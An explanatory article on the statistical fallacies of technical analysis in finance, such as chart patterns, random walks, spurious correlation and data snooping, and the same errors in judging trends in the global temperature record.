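# Technical analysis fallacies in finance and the same errors in reasoning about climate and other complex systems

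## What chartists infer from prices, and what a trend is

Technical analysis, or charting, is the attempt to forecast prices from past prices and trading volumes alone. Chartists apply it to shares, currencies, commodities and anything else that trades often enough to leave a record. To judge whether a steel company's shares are cheap, a fundamental analyst reads its accounts and the news about its competitors. A technical analyst reads the chart of the share price and in principle doesn't need to know anything else about the company, including its name.

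People extend a line on a graph of global temperature, Arctic sea ice, a fish population or an epidemic much as a chartist extends a line of prices, and they make similar mistakes. Such an inference is a fallacy if the data do not support it, even if the conclusion is true. Someone who decides after two hot summers that the planet is warming is right, but for a bad reason, since two cool summers would have persuaded them of the opposite.

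### From Dow to Edwards and Magee

The American tradition begins with Charles Dow, the founder of The Wall Street Journal, who died in 1902. Dow set out his ideas only in remarks scattered through editorials on speculation, most of them from his last two years. William Peter Hamilton, a colleague who later edited the paper, turned them into a system. Hamilton (1922), in *The Stock Market Barometer*, describes three simultaneous movements: a primary swing of a year or more, secondary reactions against it that last some weeks, and a daily fluctuation of little importance. He followed them in two averages of share prices, one for industrial companies and one for railroads, and expected the two to agree in any primary swing. He called the result a barometer because he thought that prices summed up everything Wall Street knew about business in the months ahead. Alfred Cowles tested Hamilton's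 forecasting record in 1934 and judged it a failure, but Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998), in *The Dow Theory*, reexamined Cowles's evidence and reached the opposite conclusion.

Richard Schabacker, a financial writer at Forbes, catalogued the shapes that prices form on charts. *Richard W. Schabacker's Gift to Technical Analysis* (Schade 2015, in the magazine Financial History) traces the later textbooks to a course of twelve weekly lessons that Schabacker sold for $100 in 1932. His brother-in-law Robert Edwards and John Magee popularized the material in *Technical Analysis of Stock Trends*, which came out in 1948 and has gone through at least ten editions.

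In their opening chapter, *The technical approach to trading and investing*, Edwards and Magee define technical analysis as recording the history of trading and then "deducing from that pictured history the probable future trend". They thought it futile to estimate what a share is really worth. U.S. Steel sold for $261 in the early fall of 1929 and for $22 in June 1932, while the company's book value per share fell only from about $204 to $187. They argued that the market price already reflects whatever the accountants know, along with the hopes, fears and private information of everyone else in the market.

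Many professionals have found charting persuasive, or at least useful. *Seven Pitfalls of Technical Analysis* (Caporale and Plastun, 2023) dismisses it as "voodoo finance" but cites a 1992 survey in which at least 90 percent of foreign-exchange dealers gave it some weight.

### One share price, read three ways

Suppose that a share closes eighteen successive weeks at these invented prices:

90, 93, 97, 101, 106, 110, 105, 100, 107, 114, 120, 113, 106, 101, 106, 109, 104, 98

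A support level is a price at which earlier falls have stopped. The share fell to 100 in week 8 and to 101 in week 14, and recovered both times, so a chartist would mark support at about 100 and expect buyers to return at that price. Once the price falls clearly below that level, as it does in week 18, the chartist concludes that the buyers have gone and further falls are likely.

A moving average is the mean of the last few prices, recalculated each week. Traders often use a short average, which follows the price closely, and a long one, which lags. They buy when the short average crosses above the long one, a crossover that InformIT's *Introduction to Technical Analysis*, a chapter from a textbook for practitioners, uses as its example of a trading signal. They sell when the short average crosses below. With averages of four and ten weeks, the short one is 110.0 and the long one is 108.2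 in week 14. In week 15 the short one falls to 106.5 while the long one stays at 108.2, which is a signal to sell. The signal comes four weeks after the top, when the price has already fallen from 120 to 106. Shorter averages would react sooner but give more false alarms.

The same numbers contain a head-and-shoulders, the best-known chart pattern. It has three peaks with the highest in the middle, here 110, 120 and 109. The neckline is a line through the two troughs between them, at 100 and 101. CrossTrade's *Head and Shoulders*, a vendor's guide for traders, treats the pattern as formed only once the price falls below the neckline, which happens here in week 18. The guide also gives the conventional way to set a price target, which is to subtract the head's height above the neckline from the price at the break. The height here is about 19.5 points, so the forecast is about 82.

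Chartists usually find such shapes by eye. *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (Lo, Mamaysky and Wang, 2000) defines the head-and-shoulders in a way that a computer can apply. The pattern needs five successive turning points, beginning with a peak. The third, the head, must be higher than the first and fifth, which are the shoulders. Each shoulder must be within 1.5 percent of the shoulders' average, and each trough within 1.5 percent of the troughs' average. The invented share meets these conditions. By this definition the pattern is complete at the right shoulder, in week 16, when the price is 109. CrossTrade's guide would have the trader wait until week 18, when the price is 98.

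A chartist using any of the three methods would have sold by week 18. But the eighteen prices are consistent with a price of either 94 or 106 in week 19. To choose between the two, one would need to know what prices did after the same signal on many other occasions, excluding those that suggested the signal.

### What the readings take for granted

Chartists who forecast from a head-and-shoulders pattern assume that shapes recur and that what followed the shape before will tend to follow it again. This is one of five basic assumptions that InformIT adopts from Edwards and Magee. The common defense is that investors' greed and fear stay the same from one generation to the next.

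The crossover rule assumes that moves continue. Edwards and Magee wrote that trends tend to go on until something changes the balance of supply and demand. In Financial History's summary of Schabacker, a trend keeps its direction until it reverses. This last statement is true of every series, including a run of coin tosses, so it can't be used to forecast. The claim becomes testable if it means that a further rise is more likely after a rise than it would otherwise be.

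Hamilton also predicted long moves from short ones. He watched for what traders called a "line", a period of weeks in which both averages stayed within a narrow band. In his example, the industrials stayed between 70 and 74 and the railroads between 73 and 77. If both then rose a point or two above the band, he considered it strongly bullish. One such break in 1921 came at the start of a rise that continued into 1922. But he acknowledged that a break could equally mean a secondary rally in a falling market, so the signal alone could not show whether prices would rise for a few weeks or for a year or more.

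Finally, a chartist has to believe that turns are visible as they happen. Edwards and Magee thought they usually were. But in an editorial that Hamilton quotes, Dow warned that traders often cannot tell whether a rise is over, because a sharp secondary reaction and the beginning of a real decline look the same at the time.

These assumptions sometimes conflict. Dow thought that a primary movement generally brings a reaction of at least three-eighths of its size, so a stock that has gained ten points will probably lose four. A ten-point gain is therefore a reason to expect both a further rise and a fall. Both may happen over different periods, but Dow added that nobody can tell the length of a primary movement in advance. Without knowing the length, a trader cannot tell which expectation to act on.

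### The efficient-market objection

Edwards and Magee's premise that the price already reflects everything anyone knows weakens their case for reading charts, because it implies that the price also reflects the chart, which everyone can see. Suppose a head-and-shoulders pattern did tend to come before a fall. Traders who knew this would sell as soon as the right shoulder formed, the price would drop at once, and those who waited for the neckline to break would have little left to gain. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains the mechanism for a favorable signal, where competing traders bid the price up until it fully reflects the signal.

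The economist Eugene Fama turned this into a testable hypothesis. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) calls a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" the available information, and sorts tests of efficiency by the kind of information involved, which in the weak form is past prices. If the weak form holds, no trading rule based only on past prices has an expected return above the equilibrium return, which is roughly what investors can expect from holding assets of the same risk.

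The weak form of the hypothesis allows shares to rise on average, so anyone who holds them can gain without looking at a chart. It also allows the size of price changes to be predictable even where their direction is not. Fama notes that large daily changes tend to follow large daily changes, with apparently random signs. For practical purposes, the weak form even allows some dependence in direction, provided that trading on it would not cover the costs of dealing. For the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, over roughly 1957 to 1962, the correlation between one day's price change and the next averaged 0.026. A correlation of 0.06 would have been statistically significant in samples of that size, yet it would account for only 0.36 percent of the variation in the next day's change. The weak form concerns only forecasts from past prices; Fama's stronger forms deal with forecasts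 from company accounts and other information. He did not expect any form of the hypothesis to be literally true. Data are needed to establish whether particular trading rules have beaten the market.

Chartists reply that their forecasts may be self-fulfilling because so many traders watch the charts. Caporale and Plastun regard this as the main argument for technical analysis. It could well happen for a time, but a trader who expects the crowd to sell at the neckline has every reason to sell before it does, and traders then compete to sell earlier still.

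The weak-form argument depends on people who can profit from a forecast and who change the price by doing so. Forecasting next year's global temperature does not change that temperature. A pattern in a climate record can therefore persist after people discover it, and the weak-form argument is no reason to doubt it.

### Signal, noise and two kinds of rising series

To ask whether a series has a trend, one needs some idea of what lies beneath the observed numbers. The usual starting point is the signal-plus-noise model:

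x(t) = f(t) + e(t)

The observed value at time t, x(t), is the sum of a signal f(t) and noise e(t). The signal is a smooth underlying course, and the noise consists of fluctuations around it that carry no information about where the signal will go next. The trend is the rate of change of f. The difference between two observed values includes the change in the noise as well as the change in the signal, so it does not measure the trend alone.

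Only x is observable, so splitting it into two parts requires deciding how smooth f should be. Lo and colleagues, who model prices this way, estimate f by averaging neighboring prices, and they first used a standard statistical criterion to set the width of the neighborhood. They showed the resulting curves to professional chartists, who all found them too smooth. Lo and colleagues then cut the width to 0.3 times the original, a step they admit is ad hoc. Averaging over a narrower neighborhood keeps more of the bends that make up chart patterns. Some of what had been removed as noise was therefore counted as signal because experienced chartists expected to see it.

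More fundamentally, the model assumes that the series has an underlying course to return to. Two invented series show what depends on this assumption. Both start at 100, rise by 2 per step on average, and receive the same ten random shocks.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | +1 | −2 | +6 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Trend-stationary | 103 | 102 | 112 | 107 | 110 | 114 | 113 | 119 | 116 | 121 |
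| Random walk with drift | 103 | 103 | 111 | 112 | 114 | 118 | 119 | 124 | 124 | 127 |

A trend-stationary series keeps returning to a fixed trend line. Here the line runs 102, 104, 106 and so on up to 120, and each value is the line plus that step's shock. A random walk has no such line. Each value is the previous value plus the drift, which is the average step of 2, plus a new shock. The +6 shock at step 3 therefore remains in every later value of the random walk, but it affects the trend-stationary series only at step 3. By step 4 that series is at 107, one below its line.

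A forecaster who knows the true slope will predict 140 for the trend-stationary series at step 20, the value of the line, regardless of what happened at step 10. For the random walk, the forecaster starts from the latest value, 127, and adds ten steps of 2 to get 147. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, the margin of error for the trend-stationary series is about s at any distance, while for the random walk it grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead, reaching 2s after four steps and 10s after a hundred.

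In practice, the slope has to be estimated from the data. Both series look like ragged upward lines on a chart, but the random walk contains little information about its slope. The natural estimate of its drift is the average step, (127 − 100)/10 = 2.7, which depends only on the first and last values. A least-squares line through the trend-stationary series uses all ten values and gives 1.92, much closer to the true slope of 2.

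Fama points out that if prices follow a random walk, past returns are still the best available guide to the distribution of future returns, including their average and spread. But the order of past returns does not help predict future ones. This is a serious problem for chartists, because a head-and-shoulders depends entirely on that order. If the seventeen weekly steps of the invented share were shuffled, the shape would almost certainly disappear, while the average step and the spread would stay the same.

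Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, is the usual measure of whether order matters. At a lag of k steps it is

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(x(t−k) − x̄) / Σ (x(t) − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the series. Fama's 0.026 is r(1), for daily price changes. It makes a great difference whether one measures the changes or the levels. The steps of a random walk have no autocorrelation apart from sampling error, while its levels, over a long record, have an autocorrelation close to 1 at short lags, because each level contains all the shocks that went into the one before.

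Many real series lie in between. Suppose a series keeps 60 percent of its distance from the trend line at each step. A shock of 6 then shrinks to 3.6 after one step, 2.2 after two and about 0.5 after five. The series is still trend-stationary, but it can spend several steps in a row on one side of its line, which is easy to mistake for a change of slope. Ten such values also hold less information about the trend than ten independent ones.

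### The temperature record

The most useful non-market series to compare with prices is the global mean surface temperature. It starts in 1850 or 1880, depending on who compiles it, and combines thermometer readings from weather stations on land with sea-surface temperatures from ships and buoys. For each place, the compilers calculate how far the temperature is from that place's own average over a reference period. They call this difference an anomaly, and they average the anomalies over the Earth's surface. They use anomalies instead of raw readings because a mountain station may be ten degrees colder than its neighbor in the valley, yet both may be one degree above normal in the same month.

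Climate scientists attribute movements in this record to forcings and internal variability. A forcing is an outside influence on the Earth's energy balance, such as greenhouse gases, aerosols or volcanic dust. Internal variability is fluctuation that arises without forcing. The most familiar example is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures across much of the globe. In the signal-plus-noise model, the response to forcing is the signal, and internal variability and measurement error are the noise.

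The signal in the global temperature record departs from a straight line because greenhouse gases have built up at a changing pace and because the haze from a large eruption, such as Pinatubo in 1991, cools the planet for a year or two. The noise is correlated from one month to the next, since an El Niño lasts for most of a year and its warmth lingers. Departures from the signal do fade, partly because a warmer surface loses heat to space faster, and in that respect the record is more like the trend-stationary series than the random walk. Since the 1970s, the temperature has risen by roughly 0.2 °C per decade. A strong El Niño can add 0.1 to 0.2 °C to a single year, as much as the trend adds in five to ten years.

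## Seeing trends in series that have none

A random walk can look like a trend even without drift. If we remove the drift of 2 per step from the random walk in the table above and keep the same ten shocks, it runs 101, 99, 105, 104, 104, 106, 105, 108, 106, 107. On a chart this looks like a market rising slowly after an early dip, though the rise comes only from random shocks.

Shocks to a random walk never fade, so an early run of gains stays in the total, and later shocks are as likely to add to it as to cancel it. About 41 percent of long driftless random walks spend at least nine-tenths of their time on one side of the starting point, though most people would expect a fair game to spend about half its time on each side.

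### Random series that pass for markets

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the British statistician Udny Yule calculated how strongly such series tilt, using ten successive values of a driftless random walk. If the first value is 1 unit above the average of the ten, the second will on average be 0.68 above it, the fifth 0.05 below and the tenth 0.58 below, so the sample slopes downward on average. If the first value is below the average, the sample slopes upward on average. With ten independent values, if the first is 1 unit above the average, each of the other nine is expected to be 0.11 below it, so those nine have no expected slope.

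Random walks also produce chart patterns. If the steps are symmetric, each peak is as likely to be higher than the previous one as lower, so the middle peak is the highest in one out of four sets of three successive peaks. Some of those sets will also have nearly level shoulders and troughs, which is enough to make a head-and-shoulders pattern.

In *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series*, Working (1934) observed that many economic series, especially sensitive commodity prices, are far from random but have largely random changes. He called a running total of random numbers a "random-difference series" and offered one for analysts to use. He thought economic theory had barely taken into account the resemblance between such totals and real economic series, and that the usual statistical methods made almost no allowance for it.

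In 1959, Harry Roberts, a statistician at the University of Chicago, drew random changes from a bell curve, added them to an arbitrary starting price, and found that the result looked a lot like the Dow Jones Industrial Average (Williams and Dobelman, *The Birth of the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, 2020).

Arditti and McCollough (1978), in *Can analysts distinguish between real and randomly generated stock prices*, tested whether a trained eye can tell real price charts from random ones, as chartists could claim. For each of five well-known stocks, they drew one chart of the actual prices and two of random series, then asked investment analysts to pick the real one without knowing the company or the period. They found no evidence that the analysts could do so consistently.

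The test used only five stocks, and a failure to tell the charts apart doesn't prove that prices are random. Fama found an average correlation of 0.026 between one day's change and the next for the Dow stocks, which would be too small to see on any chart. But if random series regularly produce the shapes that chartists trade on, finding one in a price chart is no evidence that it means anything.

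### Waves from lottery numbers

Chance can produce cycles too. Eugen Slutzky, a Soviet statistician whose name most economists now spell Slutsky, published the classic demonstration in Russian in 1927. The English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), adds up the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery ten at a time, first digits 1 to 10, then digits 2 to 11, and so on. The digits are independent, but neighboring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. Sums k places apart have a correlation of (10 − k)/10, which reaches zero at ten places.

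The sums therefore rise and fall gradually. Slutzky plotted a stretch of them next to an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines look much alike. He plotted only 126 of about a thousand sums, so his choice of stretch may explain some of the likeness. In a comparison that is harder to dismiss, he summed the sums again, which gave smoother waves, and measured how long each rise and fall lasted. The standard deviation of these lengths was 48.6 percent of their mean, compared with 47.0 percent for 93 real business cycles in twelve countries.

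Parts of the random series even looked strictly periodic. In one stretch of 240 points, Slutzky subtracted the five longest waves, and the remainder stayed close to a regular 40-point wave for six cycles. He concluded that such a "regime" can last for several cycles but eventually breaks down.

Economists have read this result in two ways, which Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, calls "statistical" and "real". On the statistical reading, the smoothing creates the waves, so anyone who averages data before looking for cycles should be careful, including a chartist who uses a ten-week moving average. On the real reading, the economy itself does the summing. Slutzky's example is a crop, whose size depends on many days of rain. Booms and slumps would then be real but follow no timetable. In Slutzky's simplest series, today's sum contains no information about a sum ten or more places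 ahead.

### Nonsense correlations and spurious regression

Two series that each rise or fall by chance will also seem related. Yule's example was the share of English marriages held in the Church of England, which fell along with the death rate between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of +0.9512. He imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science, but thought the correlation was obviously meaningless.

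In the standard test, the correlation between two unrelated variables in a sample of n pairs has a standard error of about 1/√n, here 0.147. The observed correlation was 6.45 times as large, implying odds of many millions to one against a chance result. But the formula assumes that each pair is independent of the one before. A year's marriages and deaths are close to those of the previous year, so the 46 pairs provided far less evidence than 46 independent pairs would have.

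To see how much this mattered, Yule made his own series by drawing playing cards and numbered counters. He calculated 600 correlations for each of three types of series, using ten values from each series. The table shows how many exceeded 0.6 and 0.9 in either direction.

| Type of series | Beyond 0.6 | Beyond 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | 34 | 1 |
| Random walks | 190 | 16 |
| Running totals of correlated steps | 470 | 220 |

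With ten pairs, the usual test calls a correlation significant at the 5 percent level if it is stronger than about 0.63, whether positive or negative, because the noise the test assumes would produce one that strong less than 5 percent of the time. The independent values behaved roughly as the test assumes. But almost a third of the correlations between random walks were stronger than 0.6, as were more than three-quarters of those between series of the third type. In the third type, a rise tends to follow a rise, so a short sample usually moves in one direction throughout.

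Yule judged that only the third type would "tend definitely to mislead". For random walks, he found only that the correlations had a larger standard error than the formula gave, about 0.51 instead of 0.32. His judgment was reasonable for samples of ten, but the problem gets worse as samples get longer. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of independent walks with 100, 500 and 2,000 values. The spread of the correlations was about 0.49 at every length, while the formula's standard error falls to 0.022 at 2,000 values. In the walks of 2,000 values, 39.7 percent of the correlations were beyond 0.5.

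More data doesn't help because a long random walk, shrunk to the size of a short one, has the same statistical properties and tilts just as much. The correlation between two unrelated random walks also doesn't settle on a long-run value, although Yule thought that a nonsense correlation would disappear if the variables were observed for long enough.

Using ranks instead of values doesn't solve the problem either. Xie and Zhu ranked the values in each series by size, which removes the influence of extreme values, and applied two standard tests at the 5 percent level. The tests found a relation between unrelated random walks about 94 percent of the time. Xie and Zhu had to raise the threshold for Spearman's test, one of the two, from 0.044 to 0.813 to bring its error rate down to 5 percent.

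Economists call the regression version of this mistake spurious regression, a name from Clive Granger and Paul Newbold. In 1974 they repeatedly regressed one simulated random walk on another that was independent of it, with 50 values in each. The usual t test, which divides an estimate by its standard error, showed a significant relation in about three-quarters of the regressions.

Time can take the place of the second series, as it does when someone draws a straight line through a price chart. Suppose a driftless random walk has n steps and its shocks have a standard deviation of s. The slope of a least-squares line through it has a standard deviation of about 1.1s/√n, but the textbook formula, which treats the deviations from the line as independent, gives a standard error of about 0.9s/n. The true spread is larger by a factor of about 1.2√n, which is 12 for a hundred steps. With a hundred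 steps, the trend will test as significant in roughly 87 percent of cases, even though none of the walks has a trend.

The line also appears to fit well. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang reported in 1984 that a time trend fitted to a driftless random walk has an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of about 0.44, whatever the length of the series. A straight line that accounts for almost half of the movement in a share price therefore fits no better than it would fit a random walk.

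The usual remedy is to work with changes instead of levels. When Xie and Zhu correlated independent steps instead of the running totals, the spread of the correlations at 100 values was 0.1, exactly what the formula gives. But working with changes can hide a real trend if the series does return to a trend line. The trend in global temperature adds about 0.02 °C a year, much less than the variation from year to year, so a test based only on yearly changes can easily miss it.

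### How many observations a correlated record is worth

In many series, shocks fade, as in the example above, where 60 percent of the distance from the trend line remained after each step. The correlation between two independent series of this kind does settle toward zero as the record grows, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes. The ordinary tests then need only a correction.

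The correction is easiest to derive for an average. If n values are independent and each has variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/n. If neighboring values have a correlation of ρ, values two steps apart a correlation of ρ², and so on, then each value partly repeats those before and after it. In a long record, the variance of the mean becomes

(σ²/n)(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n)(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

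The record is therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent values, its effective sample size:

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With 50 yearly values and an autocorrelation of ρ = 0.6, the effective sample size is 50 × 0.4/1.6 = 12.5. The variance of the mean is therefore four times what the ordinary formula gives, and the standard error is twice as large. The standard error of a fitted line's slope also roughly doubles. The correction is smaller for the correlation between two such series, because the formula uses the product of their autocorrelations, here 0.36, in place of ρ. The 50 pairs are then equivalent to about 23.5 independent pairs.

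Short records tend to give too low an estimate of ρ, which makes the formula overstate the number of independent values. For a record of 50 values, if the true ρ is 0.6 but the estimate is 0.5, the formula gives 16.7 independent values instead of 12.5. The correction also fails as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.99, it would count the 50 values as a quarter of one observation.

For recent warming, the correction makes little difference. If the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and ρ is 0.6, the textbook standard error of the slope over 50 years is about 0.01 °C per decade and the corrected one is about 0.02. A trend of 0.2 °C per decade is still ten corrected standard errors from zero.

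### Whether the warming trend is significant

In 2005 the hydrologists Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins argued that this kind of noise may be the wrong standard. With ρ fixed at 0.6, a disturbance has almost vanished after ten years, since 0.6¹⁰ is about 0.006. Cohn and Lins considered long-term persistence, in which correlations fade so slowly that they still matter after decades or centuries. Hydrologists have taken this possibility seriously since Harold Hurst found signs of it in records of the Nile.

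In the simplest model of such noise, the correlation between values k steps apart falls roughly as k^(2H−2), where H, the Hurst exponent, is between 0.5 and 1. An average of n values is about as precise as an average of n^(2−2H) independent ones. With H = 0.8, the correlation between neighboring years is 0.52, a little less than in the example with ρ = 0.6, but it is still 0.19 between years a decade apart.

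| Record | Worth with ρ = 0.6 | Worth with H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 years | 250 | 16 |

Cohn and Lins accepted that the temperature had risen. They argued that a rise can only be called significant relative to an assumption about how the climate behaves on its own, and that if the climate has long-term persistence, tests that ignore it overstate significance. This is correct, and a century and a half of thermometer readings is too short a record to rule out slow natural swings by statistics alone.

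The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad replied in *Naturally trendy?* (2005), a post on the blog RealClimate. He accepts that trend tests depend on their assumptions, but objects that Cohn and Lins "pitch statistics against physics". The planet's surface cannot warm without a source of energy, so persistence needs a physical source. He adds that if the climate followed a random walk, rises like the recent one would have occurred throughout history, whereas the historical climate seems to have been fairly stable. With independent yearly steps of 0.1 °C, a random walk would typically drift about 3 °C in a thousand years and 10 °C in ten thousand, which supports his point.

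That rules out a random walk, but long-term persistence is a weaker assumption. A series with H = 0.8 keeps returning to its average, but slowly. One reader similarly objected under the post that a complete random walk was a straw man and that the real question was how much autocorrelation the data have.

Benestad's argument about circularity is stronger. An outside influence that grows over decades makes each year's temperature resemble the next year's. If analysts estimate persistence from a record that already contains this influence, they count part of the warming as noise, and then find that the noise is large enough to explain the warming. Suppose a temperature record consists of a steady rise of 0.2 °C per decade plus independent yearly noise of 0.1 °C. Over 50 years, its raw autocorrelation at one year will be about 0.84, even though the noise itself has no autocorrelation. By the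 formula above, the 50 years would then seem to contain only about four independent observations.

An analyst can avoid this by estimating the trend and the persistence together. That works in the example because the signal is a straight line. The climate's response to actual forcing isn't, so subtracting a straight line leaves the bends in the remainder, where they look like persistence. Subtracting a flexible curve instead may also remove slow natural swings, which would make the noise seem smaller than it is. The analyst can't determine from the temperature record alone how flexible the curve should be.

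Benestad therefore proposed estimating the noise from climate models run for long periods with constant forcing. He wrote that no model produced a rise like the observed one unless it included an enhanced greenhouse effect. This avoids the circularity because the simulated noise contains no greenhouse trend, but it depends on the models having enough slow variability. If real oceans exchange heat with the surface over centuries more strongly than simulated ones do, the observed warming will look more unusual than it is.

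He also argued that long-term persistence can't be much of a problem because year-to-year fluctuations, such as El Niño, are so hard to predict far ahead. This is less convincing, because although a correlation of 0.19 across ten years is nearly useless for forecasting any single year, many such correlations together can greatly increase the uncertainty of a trend.

Britain's Met Office had judged the rise in temperature since the nineteenth century using a straight line with first-order autocorrelated noise. Douglas Keenan, a former financial trader, pointed out that another model fitted the data much better. In that model, each year's change depends on the previous three changes, there is no drift, and shocks shift the level permanently, as in a random walk. His best argument is that scientists who call a trend significant should justify their noise model, and that a model which fits worse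 than an obvious rival is a poor choice.

The rival model can wander, so it will follow the bends in the record better than a straight line can, whether they come from chance or from forcing. Its better fit therefore doesn't make it a good description of the climate. Keenan's comparison is evidence against the straight line, but it doesn't show whether the warming has a cause.

In 2015 Keenan offered $100,000 to anyone who could tell whether each of 1,000 computer-generated series had an added trend and be right about at least 900, but nobody won. He had generated them all with a trendless random model, then added trends averaging 1 °C per century, up or down, to some. Each series had 135 values, like the yearly temperature record at the time.

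Whether anyone can win such a contest depends almost entirely on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and ρ = 0.6, the standard error of a 135-year trend is about 0.04 °C per century, so a trend of 1 °C per century would stand out in every series. If the series are random walks with yearly steps of 0.1 °C, the standard error is about 0.86 °C per century, and even the best possible method would misclassify far more than one series in ten. The contest showed that trends are hard to detect in noise like Keenan's, but sorting his series could not show whether the Earth's temperature has noise like that.

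A statistical test can reject a particular noise model, and it easily rejects one in which temperature varies independently each year around a constant mean. But with a single record of this length, it cannot distinguish a slow response to forcing from equally slow natural swings. That requires evidence from outside the series, such as older climate records that show how large natural swings have been, or measurements of where the extra heat is coming from.

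## Choosing the rule or the period after seeing the data

Even with the right noise model, a significance test assumes that the analyst decided what to test before looking at the results. At the 5 percent level, a useless trading rule has a 5 percent chance of passing. If someone tests 20 independent useless rules, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Presenting a rule that passed as if it were the only one tested is data snooping, which means choosing a rule, pattern or period because of how it looks in the data, then testing it on the same data.

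### How good the best useless rule looks

Suppose we score each rule by dividing its average profit by the standard error of that average. The scores of useless rules then vary around zero, roughly like draws from a standard bell curve. Among N independent useless rules, the number we expect to score above z is N times the area of the curve beyond z, and that area shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best score should therefore lie near the point where the expected number falls to one:

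N e^(−z²/2) = 1, so z = √(2 ln N)

| Number of useless rules | √(2 ln N) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 7,846 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The approximation is somewhat too high, but it shows how the best score grows with the number of rules tried. If the yearly profits of useless rules have a standard deviation of 15 percent and each rule has a ten-year record, the standard error of a rule's average yearly profit is 15/√10, or about 4.7 percent. The best of 20 such rules will show an average profit of about 9 percent a year, and the best of 1,000 about 15 percent.

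The expected best score grows slowly, however. Going from 20 rules to almost 8,000 only doubles it, so a rule that scored 6 would still be impressive after a search through thousands.

Trading rules are not independent. A 50-day and a 51-day moving average give nearly the same signals, so trying both is little different from trying one. Correcting for a search requires knowing how many rules people tried and how closely the rules' results are related. The number is usually unknown, because few people record the rules that failed.

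### Twenty-six rules on the Dow

In 1992 the economists William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron published some of the strongest evidence for trading rules. They applied 26 rules to the daily closing values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. Most were moving-average rules like the crossover rule described earlier. The others were to buy when the index rose above its highest value of the last 50, 150 or 200 days and sell when it fell below its lowest. All 26 did better than holding cash.

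To guard against data snooping, Brock and his colleagues reported the results of every rule they tested, used ninety years of prices and checked that the results held in separate subperiods. But they could not calculate the probability of getting the whole set of results by chance, because several rules usually do well on the same days.

Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron (1992) could not say how the 26 trading rules they tested had become popular. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, argue that investors may have tried thousands of rules and paid attention to the ones that happened to do well. Even a careful researcher who tests only well-known rules may therefore be testing the winners of a search that other people made on the same prices. Sullivan, Timmermann and White wanted to know whether the rules' success was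 a product of such searching, like the result the investment manager David Leinweber got when he searched a United Nations CD-ROM and found that the best single predictor of the S&P 500 share index was butter production in Bangladesh.

Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the search by assembling 7,846 rules of types that traders had used during a substantial part of the century and applying them to the Dow from 1897 to 1996. A few choices produce many moving-average rules. Fifteen lengths, from 2 to 250 days, give 15 rules that compare the price with an average and 105 that compare two averages. A trader can use each of these 120 rules unchanged, or add one of eight minimum margins, four waiting times or four fixed holding periods. That makes 120 × 17 = 2,040 rules, and Sullivan and colleagues added nine more to cover all the rules of the 1992 study.

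### The Reality Check

To account for the search, they used White's Reality Check, a test that estimates how well the best of all the rules would have done if none had a real advantage. When the criterion is the average return, the procedure is as follows.

1. Calculate each rule's average daily return over the whole record, relative to holding cash, and note the highest.
2. Make an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats, until it is as long as the original. Draw the days in consecutive runs, ten days long on average, to preserve short-term dependence. Use the same days for every rule, so that rules that usually profit together still do.
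3. Calculate each rule's average return in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. The difference is due only to the redrawing of the days.
4. Record the largest difference among all the rules.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, here 500. The corrected p-value is the share of the recorded maxima that are at least as high as the best rule's real average.

Suppose three rules have real averages of 6, 2 and −1 percent a year, and in one artificial history they average 7, 6 and 1 percent. The differences are 1, 4 and 2 percentage points, so step 4 records the largest, 4, which is less than the best rule's real average of 6. A test of the first rule alone would have recorded only 1. The Reality Check uses the largest difference because any rule in the search could have come out best by luck.

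The nominal p-value comes from applying the same procedure to the best rule alone, as if no other rules had been tried. The table compares it with the p-value that accounts for the search. With 500 repetitions, the smallest p-value the test can distinguish from zero is 0.002.

| Data | Rules searched | Best rule's return per year | Nominal p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 26 | 10.1% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
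| Dow, 1897–1986 | 7,846 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 26 | 8.6% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 7,846 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

In the original ninety years of data, the best rule bought when the Dow was above its five-day average and sold when it was below, and the search through 7,846 rules does not explain its success. The correction does change the conclusion for the later data. The best rule for the S&P 500 futures would pass an ordinary test at the 5 percent level, but if none of the rules worked, the best of them would still do at least this well about 91 percent of the time. The best rule for the Dow made only six trades from 1987 to 1996.

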